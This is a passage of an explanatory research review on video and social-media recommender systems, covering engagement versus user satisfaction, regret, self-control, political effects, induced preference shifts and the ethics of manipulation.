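The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and participants may have grown tired while answering a long list of questions about roughly twenty tweets. The ranking also influenced the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

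Milli and colleagues also tested a remedy. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and made a new list of the ten that person most wanted to see. This list contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

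The researchers avoided this in a variant that settled ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, which greatly reduced the hostility without giving people more from their own side. Both lists also drew on a very small pool, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform choosing from millions of posts might find civil posts from the other side that people would gladly read. The analysis was exploratory, so it suggests a risk but doesn't measure how large it would be in a real feed.

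A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the kind of engagement matters. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Participants rated how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as tradition or caring for others, and a language model labeled the values that posts expressed. The researchers could then check whether X's feed promoted the values each person ranked highest.

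People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 (on a scale from −1 to 1) with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the feed promoted from among those posts. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies were barely related to their values, probably because people reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. That could explain the mismatch, although Epstein and colleagues didn't test this with an experiment, and their data on personal engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people. The correlation with promoted values was more negative for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans. People also don't always want to read posts that express their values.

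### What platform staff see

Companies can compare engagement with a score for the item itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where platform staff used "quality" score to mean a rating that doesn't depend on who is looking, such as how informative or spammy a post is. Paid raters, trained models or simple rules produce these scores. Many participants said that the scores tend to fall as predicted engagement rises, by enough to cause real problems in ranking.

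The public evidence comes mostly from Facebook. An internal analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be low quality on the company's own scale. Another in 2020 found that users rated the posts with the widest reach "good for the world" less often than average, and "bad for the world" more often. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with material as it gets close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Participants found the conflict sharpest for political and health posts, and for material spread through long chains of sharing.

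Cunningham and colleagues list two exceptions, both from experiments with chronological feeds. In the 2020 test, Facebook's chronological feed showed people more from untrustworthy sources than its ranked feed did, and on Instagram the increase was 20 percent. On Twitter, people on the chronological feed saw about 8 percent more "marginally abusive" posts. In both cases the ranked feed also used quality signals, so its advantage may not come from engagement at all.

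Engagement and quality can appear to conflict in a feed only because of how its posts were selected. Suppose half of all posts are engaging and half are good, with no connection between the two, and a feed shows only posts that are at least one or the other. Every unengaging post in that feed is good, but only half of the engaging ones are. Cunningham and colleagues warn against inferring such a conflict only from what users have seen, though participants felt they had enough other evidence to believe in it.

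A low quality score doesn't prove that users are dissatisfied, either. Answers to item surveys usually agree with quality scores, but this isn't independent support, because several platforms tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched the quality measures they already had. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked its "good for the world" question because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation.

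Questions about the platform as a whole are even less useful, because ranking changes barely affect the answers. When Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 percent. In a survey of 100,000 people, those who had the new feed reported the same general well-being as a group that had gone six months without it. A survey like this would probably miss a ranking change that made everybody slightly less content.

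### Regret and control on YouTube

*YouTube Regrets* (2021) is a study by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that let them report any YouTube video they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people took part, and 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports.

Press coverage led with the finding that 71 percent of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. This means very little on its own. According to Tubefilter, the journalist Casey Newton pointed out that recommendations account for most of the time people spend on YouTube, so one would expect them to account for most of the regrets. The 71 percent almost exactly matches the share of viewing that YouTube had attributed to recommendations.

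Mozilla's rates are more informative. Volunteers reported regretting 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched and 9.6 of every 10,000 they had searched for. Regrets were rare in both cases, but the gap is some evidence that people are less happy with what YouTube recommends than with what they search for. However, people search for different things from those they browse, and a search for a song or a repair guide is less likely to lead to a video they regret.

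Reported videos had been gaining a median of 5,794 views a day, compared with 3,312 for other videos the volunteers had watched. So people could regret watching even popular videos. What made a video popular may also have contributed to the regret, if the same shocking picture drew both clicks and complaints.

Mozilla acknowledges that people who install a tool for reporting bad recommendations are unlikely to be typical viewers. More than 95 percent of the volunteers never reported anything, perhaps because they had no regrets or because they forgot about the extension. The study was also better at capturing regret about particular videos than regret about time spent watching. Someone who stayed up too late watching three hours of pleasant cooking videos would have had no particular video to report. The most common complaints that reviewers identified were about misinformation and violent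 or graphic videos, and the reviewers judged that only about 12 percent of the reported videos did not belong on YouTube or in its recommendations.

According to Tubefilter, YouTube replied that its own surveys showed users were satisfied, and that it had not been able to check Mozilla's data or its definition of regret. YouTube published no survey results with its reply. A spokesperson told TNW (2021) that the company had made more than 30 changes in a year to reduce harmful recommendations, and that viewing of borderline content that came from recommendations was now "significantly below 1%". Both sides may be right, since Mozilla's own rate works out at 0.14 percent. But people watch about a billion hours of YouTube a day, so even a tenth of one percent would be a million hours.

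*How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), a smaller study, surveyed 120 American users of the mobile app about control over their time, which is closer to the regret that Mozilla's extension would miss. All had spent at least three hours on YouTube in the previous week, and half watched for more than 101 minutes a day. Each had to name three things that made them feel most in control of their time on YouTube and three that made them feel least in control.

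| Feature | Times people named it | Share saying it weakened their control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Advertisements | 55 | 98% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Play controls, such as pause | 24 | 12% |
| Notifications | 15 | 53% |

Everyone who mentioned irrelevant recommendations said these weakened their control. People were split almost evenly on relevant ones. Some liked an app that knew their tastes, while others complained that it knew them too well and described rabbit holes and watching one documentary after another. A more accurate recommender would therefore fix the first problem but could make the second worse.

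Three people pressed "Not interested" on videos that interested them a great deal, because they knew they would otherwise watch them. YouTube's software presumably treats this as a lack of interest.

The method exaggerates some things because everybody had to list three complaints, even if they had fewer, and people tended to credit themselves for good behaviour and blame the app for bad. People attributed being in control to their own decisions in 28 answers, but attributed losing control to their own decisions in only one.

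People also don't always want control. In follow-up sessions with 13 users in Seattle, participants wanted few or no recommendations when they had come to YouTube for something in particular, such as a recipe. When they only wanted to unwind, they preferred to let YouTube choose what to show them.

### Paying people to stop

People can easily say they watch too much, so economists have looked for ways to make them back up such statements with money. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did this with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. They reported the results in *Digital Addiction* (2022) and returned to them in a policy paper, *Digital addiction* (2026). Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, web browsers and YouTube.

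The researchers offered one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. This is a sign of habit, because using the apps less for a while made it easier to keep using them less.

Another group could set daily time limits for themselves, which took effect the next day. 89 percent of them did so without being paid to, and the group's daily use fell by 22 minutes. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who always stick to their plans have no use for such limits, so participants who were willing to pay for them evidently expected to spend more time than they wanted to.

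Allcott and colleagues fed both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, caused 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimates how much use goes beyond what people would choose in advance, which the model of reflective and impulsive selves left open. The excess was under ten minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and over a hundred for 13 percent. The 2022 paper also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, whereas the two-selves model assumes that they foresee how a visit will go.

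The monetary loss is much smaller than one might expect from the number of unwanted minutes, because most of those minutes are only slightly worse than the alternative. In the model, the loss is $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is 22 cents a day, or about half a cent per unwanted minute. Across all American users, the loss is about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. If these figures are right, people are much better off having the apps but would benefit slightly from using them less.

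The changes in how people felt were also modest. Well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the group that received payments and by 0.04 in the group that set limits, though the smaller rise could be chance. Participants had chosen to join a study about phone use, and the researchers walked them through setting their limits, so the limit-setting feature alone would probably have had less effect. But reweighting the sample to resemble the national population made the estimated self-control problem larger.

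People can use a platform they wish didn't exist even if they have perfect self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), and summarise the findings in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The researchers said they would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it, so students gained nothing by naming a false price. TikTok users wanted $55 on average.

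The researchers then asked students what it would be worth to them if all participating students at the university, themselves included, gave up TikTok together. The average user would pay $24 for this. The average Instagram user would have to be paid $47 to give up the app alone, but would pay $6 for all participating students to give it up together.

Both answers can be sincere. Let $u$ be what a student gets from using TikTok while others use it, $a$ what they get from being the only one off it, and $z$ what they would get if nobody around them had it. The two questions measure different gaps:

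$$u - a = 55, \qquad u - z = -24.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $z - a = 79$. On average, a student who is left out while everyone else is on TikTok is $79 worse off over four weeks than on a campus where nobody uses it. Students spend time on the platform to avoid that loss. This undermines the idea that viewing time sets a minimum value for what people watch, because the platform's existence has made their next best alternative worse.

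The exact share of users in the trap is uncertain. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on its presence on campus, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, 46 percent put a negative value on its presence and 57 percent preferred a world without it. The two questions differ, since the first was about a month without the app on one campus, and some students may have been thinking of what would be good for their classmates. When the researchers asked about a maps app as a check, only 5 percent wanted a world without it.

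### Which findings apply to video

The Kuaishou studies are the most directly relevant because they compare viewing with opinions of the same videos. But their clips last only a few seconds, and people have more reason to abandon a bad hour-long film than a bad ten-second clip. Watch time may therefore be a better indicator of quality for long videos than it was for these clips.

Repeating the Twitter audit on YouTube would be hard because people can read twenty tweets in a few minutes, but watching twenty videos could take all day. If they rated only the titles and thumbnails, the study would measure their expectations instead of their satisfaction. The size of the Twitter effects can't be assumed to hold for video, but political videos should still be examined separately, because an average dominated by music and football could show high satisfaction even if people disliked the news videos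 that the same system chose. The finding about replies applies more to comments on videos than to watch time, because an angry reply takes seconds and few people sit through twenty minutes of something they detest.

The workshop's reports are mainly about posts, but YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos showed the same conflict on a video platform, at least in the first few weeks. The self-control estimate includes YouTube, pooled with five other kinds of app. Allcott and colleagues collected their data before short-video feeds had spread across the platforms, and they think such feeds may be among the most engaging features in social media. The share of unwanted time could well be higher now, but a 2020 experiment can't show whether it is.

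Some people stay on TikTok even though they wish it didn't exist. TikTok is a video platform, so this trap is direct evidence about video, but it depends on what other people are watching. Forty percent of these users gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. That fear has little to do with watching a video on fixing a tap, which is more like using a maps app. YouTube probably has both kinds of viewing.

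In both economic experiments, researchers changed how much people used the apps or asked them to put a price on going without them, but didn't change the ranking. Some of the 48 minutes a day would remain under any recommender, because a message from a friend or a phone on the bedside table is also tempting.

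## How far do recommendations change what people watch and want?

To isolate the effect of video recommendations, several teams have changed the recommendations people see and kept everything else the same. They measured which video people watched next, how long they kept watching, and what they liked or believed afterwards. There is strong evidence that recommendations affect the choice of the next video. The evidence on watch time is mixed, because the effect depends on what the recommendations replace. The evidence on lasting changes in taste or belief is limited, and most of it points to small effects.

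### Which video comes next

YouTube has said that recommendations drove 70 percent of viewing time, but some of that viewing might have happened without them. Someone who clicks on football highlights on the homepage, for example, might otherwise have searched for them.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate how much recommendations actually change what people watch on Netflix. It uses 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American subscribers, who had roughly 7,000 titles to choose from. Its model, like that of Aridor and colleagues, gives a title a bonus if Netflix recommends it. It infers each subscriber's taste from what they have watched before. Taste and recommendation are hard to separate because Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway. To separate them, the study relies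 on small random variations that Netflix introduces to learn about its subscribers.

They also checked the model against a five-week controlled experiment that made some categories of title more prominent and others less so. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they actually watched.

According to the model, engagement would fall by 4 percent if Netflix went back to a basic version of the method it used around 2015, by 12 percent if it showed everyone the most popular titles, and by 16 percent if it picked titles at random. Engagement here means the chance that a subscriber plays anything on a given day, not minutes watched. Zielnicki and colleagues think the true losses would be larger, because people would come to trust a bad homepage less. Even so, most viewing would probably continue.

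Recommendations have a much larger effect on which title people pick. Suppose an average subscriber has a 1 in 1,000 chance of playing a certain film without a recommendation. That figure is invented, but the ratios follow from the paper's results. A recommendation would raise the chance to about 3 in 1,000. The subscribers Netflix chooses for the film would have a chance of about 16 in 1,000 without the recommendation and about 30 in 1,000 with it. The recommendation nearly doubles their chance of watching, but they were already far more likely than average to watch the film.

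Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, yet they decline to claim that subscribers are better off, because the bonus combines different mechanisms. A recommendation may make someone aware of a film they had never heard of, or signal that a film would suit them. The value to the subscriber depends on how much each mechanism contributes, but the model measures only their total effect on choice.

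### Longer viewing, with and without recommendations

Improving even a good recommender can greatly increase viewing. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, added a measure of curiosity to the ranking on one of Asia's largest video platforms. They based it on a psychological theory that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. For example, someone who has watched several films about volcanoes may wonder about geysers, a gap that someone who has never thought about geology wouldn't notice.

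Their measure therefore uses how different a video is from what the viewer has watched, how much similar material the viewer has watched, and how large a difference the viewer has recently grown used to. Curiosity peaks at a medium difference, though the exact size varies from video to video.

For a month in 2021, 516,201 people received recommendations from either the platform's usual ranking or the same ranking with curiosity added. Adding curiosity raised the chance of a click by 2.75 percentage points and the chance of finishing the video by 1.97 points. Time spent rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation. Each person received 52 recommendations on average, so the increase comes to about 37 minutes a month per person.

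The gain in minutes is surprisingly large. The average video lasted about three minutes, so the extra clicks would add only 0.08 minutes per recommendation even if every one led to a full viewing. The other 0.63 minutes would have to come from people watching more of the videos they would have clicked anyway, or choosing longer ones. If they chose longer ones, part of the gain comes from the length bias that Google tried to remove from Shorts.

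A video can arouse more curiosity without being more valuable. Li and Tuzhilin checked their measure against how curious people said they were, which doesn't establish whether the video was worth watching. They mention headlines that withhold a story's key fact as a familiar way to exploit curiosity. The platform kept the new system, though they warn that it can backfire with people who prefer familiar videos. People over 60 responded much less favourably than younger viewers.

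A very small experiment suggests that recommending videos on the same subject can also lengthen a session. In Kim and Lee's *WATCHLENS* (2026), 30 university students used a site with 1,000 popular short videos for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. On two days, the suggestions beside each video came from its own category, and on the other two they came from all five categories on the site. Median viewing per session was 1,079 seconds with similar suggestions and 700 with mixed ones.

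The students watched only slightly more videos per session, 25 instead of 23, so most of the increase came from watching each one for longer. Two days may be too short for anyone to get bored of similar videos.

In *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2023), researchers built an app for watching YouTube videos and gave it to 46 Americans who wanted more control over their YouTube use. Each person used three versions of the app for a week each. Explore opened on an endless list of recommendations and played related videos automatically. Focus opened on a search box, with recommendations off unless the person turned them on. Switch let people move between the two.

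| Median per person | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the app | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Minutes per video | 6.6 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Searches | 5.5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Feeling of control, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 5 | 5.4 |

People started fewer videos in Focus than in Explore but stayed with each for longer. Lukoff and colleagues had expected them to spend less time in Focus, but they did not. One participant followed a yoga session with another in Focus, but in Explore went from a relaxation video to a celebrity cooking challenge to a hip-hop song.

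This result doesn't show that YouTube would gain viewing time by switching off its recommendations. The study had only 46 participants, so the difference in minutes could be due to chance, and the researchers treated it as exploratory. Explore was also a poor recommender. It offered videos popular across the United States instead of personal suggestions, and it deliberately added "viral" to every search. Participants still had the ordinary YouTube app, where by their own estimates they had been spending a median of 87 minutes a day, and they may have used it when they wanted to browse.

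The experiment shows that people don't necessarily watch more when they get more recommendations. They watched longer in Focus than in Explore and also felt more in control, which complicates the link between long viewing and lost self-control.

### The campaign that kept people awake

The bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied is the most detailed public test of how a small change to a recommender can spread. The platform is one of the largest in China, with over 400 million daily users. On a typical day, it offers a user about 400 videos over about 1.8 hours on the app.

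For the campaign, 28 actors, singers, comedians and other celebrities recorded clips, most under 30 seconds long, urging viewers to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The bonus stopped once a person had received one clip, so the campaign directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a person's daily feed.

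Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from that group with 100,000 who received the usual ranking. In the first group, 18.5 percent of people saw the clips, compared with 2.3 percent in the second. The increases of 14.75 percent in late-night use and 2.18 percent in total use are therefore averages over the whole first group, most of whom never saw a clip.

The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93 percent and total use by 13.5 percent among people who saw one because of the bonus. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no difference, which suggests that the random assignment worked.

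After the campaign, total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks and then returned to normal. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues call their explanation forced exploration. They say the recommender had rarely offered some viewers celebrity videos, so it couldn't learn that those viewers liked them until the campaign showed them one. It then kept offering related videos after the bonus ended.

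The feeds changed roughly as this account predicts. Luo and colleagues sorted videos into 38 categories and measured how often each had appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign. Categories that had appeared with them more often gained a larger share of recommendations, while books, cars and current affairs lost share.

Relative to their usual share, games gained more than twice as much as celebrity videos during the campaign and more than six times as much in the following eight weeks. If the recommender had mainly detected a taste for celebrities, we would expect celebrity videos to have gained the most. Perhaps people like to watch games late at night, in which case the extra late-night viewing could have caused some of the change in the feed rather than resulted from it.

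The account also predicts the largest change among people who had been getting a moderate number of celebrity videos, since the recommender's predictions about them would be the most uncertain. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between the groups were small and not statistically significant.

A rival explanation is that the clips worked as advertising. A friendly message from a famous actor could make someone want more celebrity videos, or feel warmer towards the whole app. To test this, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

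$$\text{videos played} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of those that people play}.$$

The recommender controls which videos people are shown, and viewers decide whether to play them. If the clips had made people want celebrity videos, willingness to play those and similar videos should have risen the most. It rose in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender choosing better videos within each category because it had learned more about each person.

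A general liking for the app would also make people more willing to play everything on it. The researchers point out that people didn't spend more time on live broadcasts, which the feed's recommender doesn't choose, but accept that they can't fully rule this explanation out. Forced exploration seems the better explanation for the change in recommendations, but advertising may account for some of the extra viewing.

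If Luo and colleagues are right, viewers already had the taste and the experiment changed only the recommender's estimate of it. If the clips worked as advertising, viewers' tastes changed too. A platform that tracks only plays would record much the same data in both cases.

### Rabbit holes and political beliefs

The best-known claim about how recommendations change people is that they lead viewers to political extremes. Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* in 2018 that YouTube kept offering more extreme versions of whatever people watched, and that it might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

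Recommenders are said to influence viewers in two ways. In a filter bubble, the recommender keeps offering videos that match the viewer's existing views. In a rabbit hole, the videos also become more extreme as the viewer keeps watching. Either effect would matter most if it changed what people believe, but many studies measure only what the recommender offers or what people watch.

Even the effect on viewing is hard to isolate, because a person with extreme views may watch extreme videos whether or not YouTube recommends them. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate the effect of recommendations from users' own preferences. They picked 125 people from a set of real Americans' viewing histories covering October 2021 to December 2022. Most of the 125 had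 watched some far-right videos.

For each person, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule: one always took the top suggestion beside the video, another picked at random from the suggestions beside it, and the last picked at random from the homepage. If $y$ is the average partisanship of the videos an account watched, the viewer's own contribution is

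$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{real person}} - y_{\text{recommendations only}}.$$

Under all three rules, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos on average than the real people did. The gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right material. The accounts also did not drift further from the centre as they went on, contrary to what the rabbit-hole version predicts.

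In another test, accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Within about 30 videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar, though they lingered on the homepage.

This is good evidence that YouTube wasn't pushing typical partisan viewers toward more extreme videos in those years. It doesn't show what happened before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender. The accounts also followed fixed rules, whereas a real person can pick the most extreme suggestion every time. The real people's histories also already included videos that YouTube had recommended to them. Subtracting one path from the other removes the recommender's effect over the last 60 videos, but counts any effect it had on a person's taste in previous years as the person's own preference.

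Automated accounts have no beliefs to change, so Liu, Hu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 people for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four suggestions, watching up to five in total. Three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video just watched for some people, while the suggestions were evenly split for others. People watched for 23 minutes on average, and answered questions about the issue roughly a week beforehand and again immediately afterwards.

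The slanted suggestions clearly changed what people watched. Compared with balanced suggestions, they lowered the share of liberal videos that conservatives watched by 12 percentage points, about the difference expected if conservatives had picked at random. Among liberals, they raised that share by 6 points.

In one experiment, slanted suggestions after a liberal opening video kept political moderates watching 7.3 minutes longer, but in another, slanted suggestions after a conservative opening video cut moderates' viewing by 4.9 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that these moderates leaned liberal and disliked the suggested videos.

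Opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions came from the same experiment on the minimum wage, in which slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to a fifth of people moving one step on every five-point question. That is small, though not negligible for less than half an hour of viewing if the effect lasted and accumulated, which nobody checked.

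In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to watch a series of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme, to simulate a rabbit hole, or stayed at the same level. Whether the videos grew more extreme made no detectable difference to people's opinions, though moderates shifted slightly towards the side whose videos they watched. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had learned something.

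Liu and colleagues leave open the possibility that recommendations radicalise some people. A short session can't show the effects of years of viewing, and a sample of this size could miss a small group of susceptible people. The recommendations in the study also weren't based on each person's viewing history.

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Cho and colleagues did manipulate histories, by altering 108 undergraduates' searches and viewing records related to the 2016 US presidential election. They concluded that the resulting recommendations reinforced the students' political beliefs. That is a reason to test personalised recommendations on more people, but the sample was about an eightieth the size of Liu and colleagues'.

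Evidence from X, a mainly text-based service, suggests that a longer test might find more of an effect. In a seven-week experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one shifted towards more conservative positions on some current issues. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the ranking was switched off. YouTube subscriptions could preserve a recommender's influence in the same way.

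### When changing the viewer pays

Any change in viewers discussed so far has been a side effect of recommendations, but a recommender could also have an incentive to change what viewers want. Micah Carroll and colleagues call such a change an induced preference shift in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They argue that a system that learns to maximise engagement over a long period can increase it by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

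A simple version of the problem shows where the incentive comes from. Let $\theta_t$ be a viewer's tastes at visit $t$, $a_t$ the videos the system offers, and $m$ the minutes the viewer watches. A system that plans ahead chooses its offers to maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, m(\theta_t, a_t), \qquad \text{where } \theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t).$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later visits count. Today's offer affects today's minutes and, through $f$, tomorrow's tastes, which affect the minutes on every later visit. If $\gamma$ is zero, only today's minutes count, so the effect on tastes has no influence on what the system offers.

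In an invented example, a viewer enjoys chess and cooking videos equally but wants only one of them on any given evening, and the system can't tell which. If the system offers a mixture, she finds something she likes and watches for 24 minutes. If it offers only cooking, she watches for 30 minutes on the evenings when she wants cooking and 10 when she wants chess, an average of 20.

Suppose that after ten evenings of nothing but cooking, her interest in chess fades and she wants cooking nine times out of ten. From then on, she watches for an average of 28 minutes an evening. Offering only cooking loses 40 minutes over the first ten evenings compared with the mixture, then gains 4 minutes an evening, so the totals are equal after 20 evenings. A system that maximizes watch time over one evening will therefore offer the mixture, while one that maximizes it over a month will offer only cooking.

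Nobody has to intend this. An algorithm that tries different sequences of videos and repeats those that get more watch time could arrive at it without representing her tastes at all. Satisfaction ratings might not reveal it, because she now likes cooking videos and may rate them highly. Her later approval can't settle which set of tastes the system should have served, though whether it wronged her is a separate question.

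Some real recommenders plan beyond the current visit. For example, the YouTube system that Wu and colleagues describe also counts viewers' satisfaction on later visits. This doesn't show that the system shifts their tastes. For that to happen, the shift must be possible within the period the system considers, and the system must find a sequence of videos that produces it.

Company decisions could have a similar effect even if the ranking formula only accounts for the next video. If engineers test two versions for several months and launch the one with more viewing, they may favour a version that has narrowed people's tastes. Long tests are a good way to detect clickbait, which eventually drives people away, but they can't detect a change that makes people easier to retain as viewers.

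Carroll and colleagues demonstrated the problem in simulations, using rules they had written for how tastes change. They also proposed predicting how a new recommender would shift preferences before releasing it, and penalising shifts that differ too much from what would happen without its influence. Someone still has to decide which shifts are acceptable, because some influences on people's tastes are good, such as a good teacher's.

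No one has publicly shown that a deployed video recommender learned to shift people's tastes because doing so increased engagement. The bedtime campaign comes closest, but people at the platform chose the clips, and the recommender most likely found tastes that already existed. The political experiments couldn't have detected this kind of learning. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested YouTube's real recommender with automated viewers, which had no tastes to shift. Liu and colleagues showed real people suggestions that didn't adapt to them.

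A platform could run the missing test by randomly assigning some people to a recommender that optimizes over months and others to one that optimizes only for the current visit. It would then offer both groups the same varied list of videos, chosen by neither recommender, and compare what they picked. If the group with the long-term recommender picked from a narrower range, that recommender would have changed what people wanted as well as what they were offered.

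## When is a recommendation persuasion, manipulation or the imposing of values?

Suppose a recommender turns a chess lover into someone who cares only for cooking, because cooking videos keep her watching for longer. A friend who cooked with her every week might change her tastes just as much, and nobody would say the friend had wronged her. Whether the recommender has wronged her depends on how it changed her tastes as well as how much.

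### What a recommendation does

A recommendation gives a video one of a few places on the screen, so the viewer sees it and misses millions of others. Viewers reasonably take that place as a suggestion that the video is worth their time. The recommendation also makes the video easier to watch than one they would have to search for, and with automatic play, watching takes no effort.

If a recommendation is advice, the platform has an adviser's duties. An adviser should sincerely think the recommendation suits the person, and should disclose any stake in whether the person follows it. We would trust a friend's film tips less if we learned that the cinema paid him for every minute we sat there. YouTube invites people to see its recommendations as advice when it says they help viewers find videos they want to watch.

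Advertisers owe people less than recommenders do. A soap company needn't recommend a rival's soap, but its adverts must be truthful and recognisable as adverts. But philosophers disagree about how often advertising manipulates people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the targets of advertising to a man assailed by demons that fill him with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, while Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very rarely manipulates anyone.

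A nudge is an arrangement of options that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, had in mind nudges towards better choices, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Automatic play works the same way, but a platform that uses it to raise watch time is steering people for its own benefit. The clips of celebrities urging Chinese viewers to go to bed were closer to what Thaler and Sunstein meant, though viewers didn't know that the platform had raised the clips' ranking.

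A recommender orders videos by what it predicts a particular person will do. This makes it more like an adviser who has a stake in the answer, and who also decides which options are most visible, than like a librarian who shelves books by author. The librarian makes no claim about the books' merit and owes readers only a consistent order.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines persuasion as changing someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can reflect on and evaluate. By this definition, a good position on the screen is not enough to persuade. A title such as "Why your sourdough spreads" gives a baker a reason to watch, but first place in the list gives her little reason beyond the fact that the platform recommends the video. Much harmless influence also gives people no good reasons. Someone who dresses up for a first date tells the other person very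 little about what they are like on an ordinary day, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and it would be odd to call that manipulation.

### Hidden, corrupting or careless

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A persuader appeals openly to someone's judgement, and a coercer leaves them only one acceptable option, but in both cases the person knows what is happening. A manipulator interferes with someone's decision without their knowledge, usually by exploiting a weakness. On this account, influence is more worrying the more closely it targets one person's weaknesses, but it only has to be hidden to count as manipulation.

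Susser and colleagues use martinis to illustrate the difference between manipulation and open influence. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends tempt you by putting the finest ones in front of you. Susser and colleagues say that this isn't manipulation, because you can see what your friends are doing. If you give in, you were weak-willed, but you made the choice yourself. Now suppose that other friends, who want you sober, secretly arrange for you to come across articles about alcohol and weight gain. These friends have manipulated you, even though you agree that you shouldn't drink.

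Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, would judge the martini friends more harshly. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what we believe we have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw our attention to what matters in it. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's levers away from these ideals, whether or not the person notices. Temptation counts as manipulative because the tempter tries to make someone most want something they don't think is best.

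For Noggle, whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own ideals. Just as a person who sincerely says something false hasn't lied, a person who sincerely tries to improve someone's beliefs or feelings hasn't manipulated them, however mistaken the attempt. The same technique can therefore be manipulation or honest counsel. Describing starving children to me vividly is moral persuasion if you do it because you think I care too little about them, but manipulation if you do it to distract me from something that matters more.

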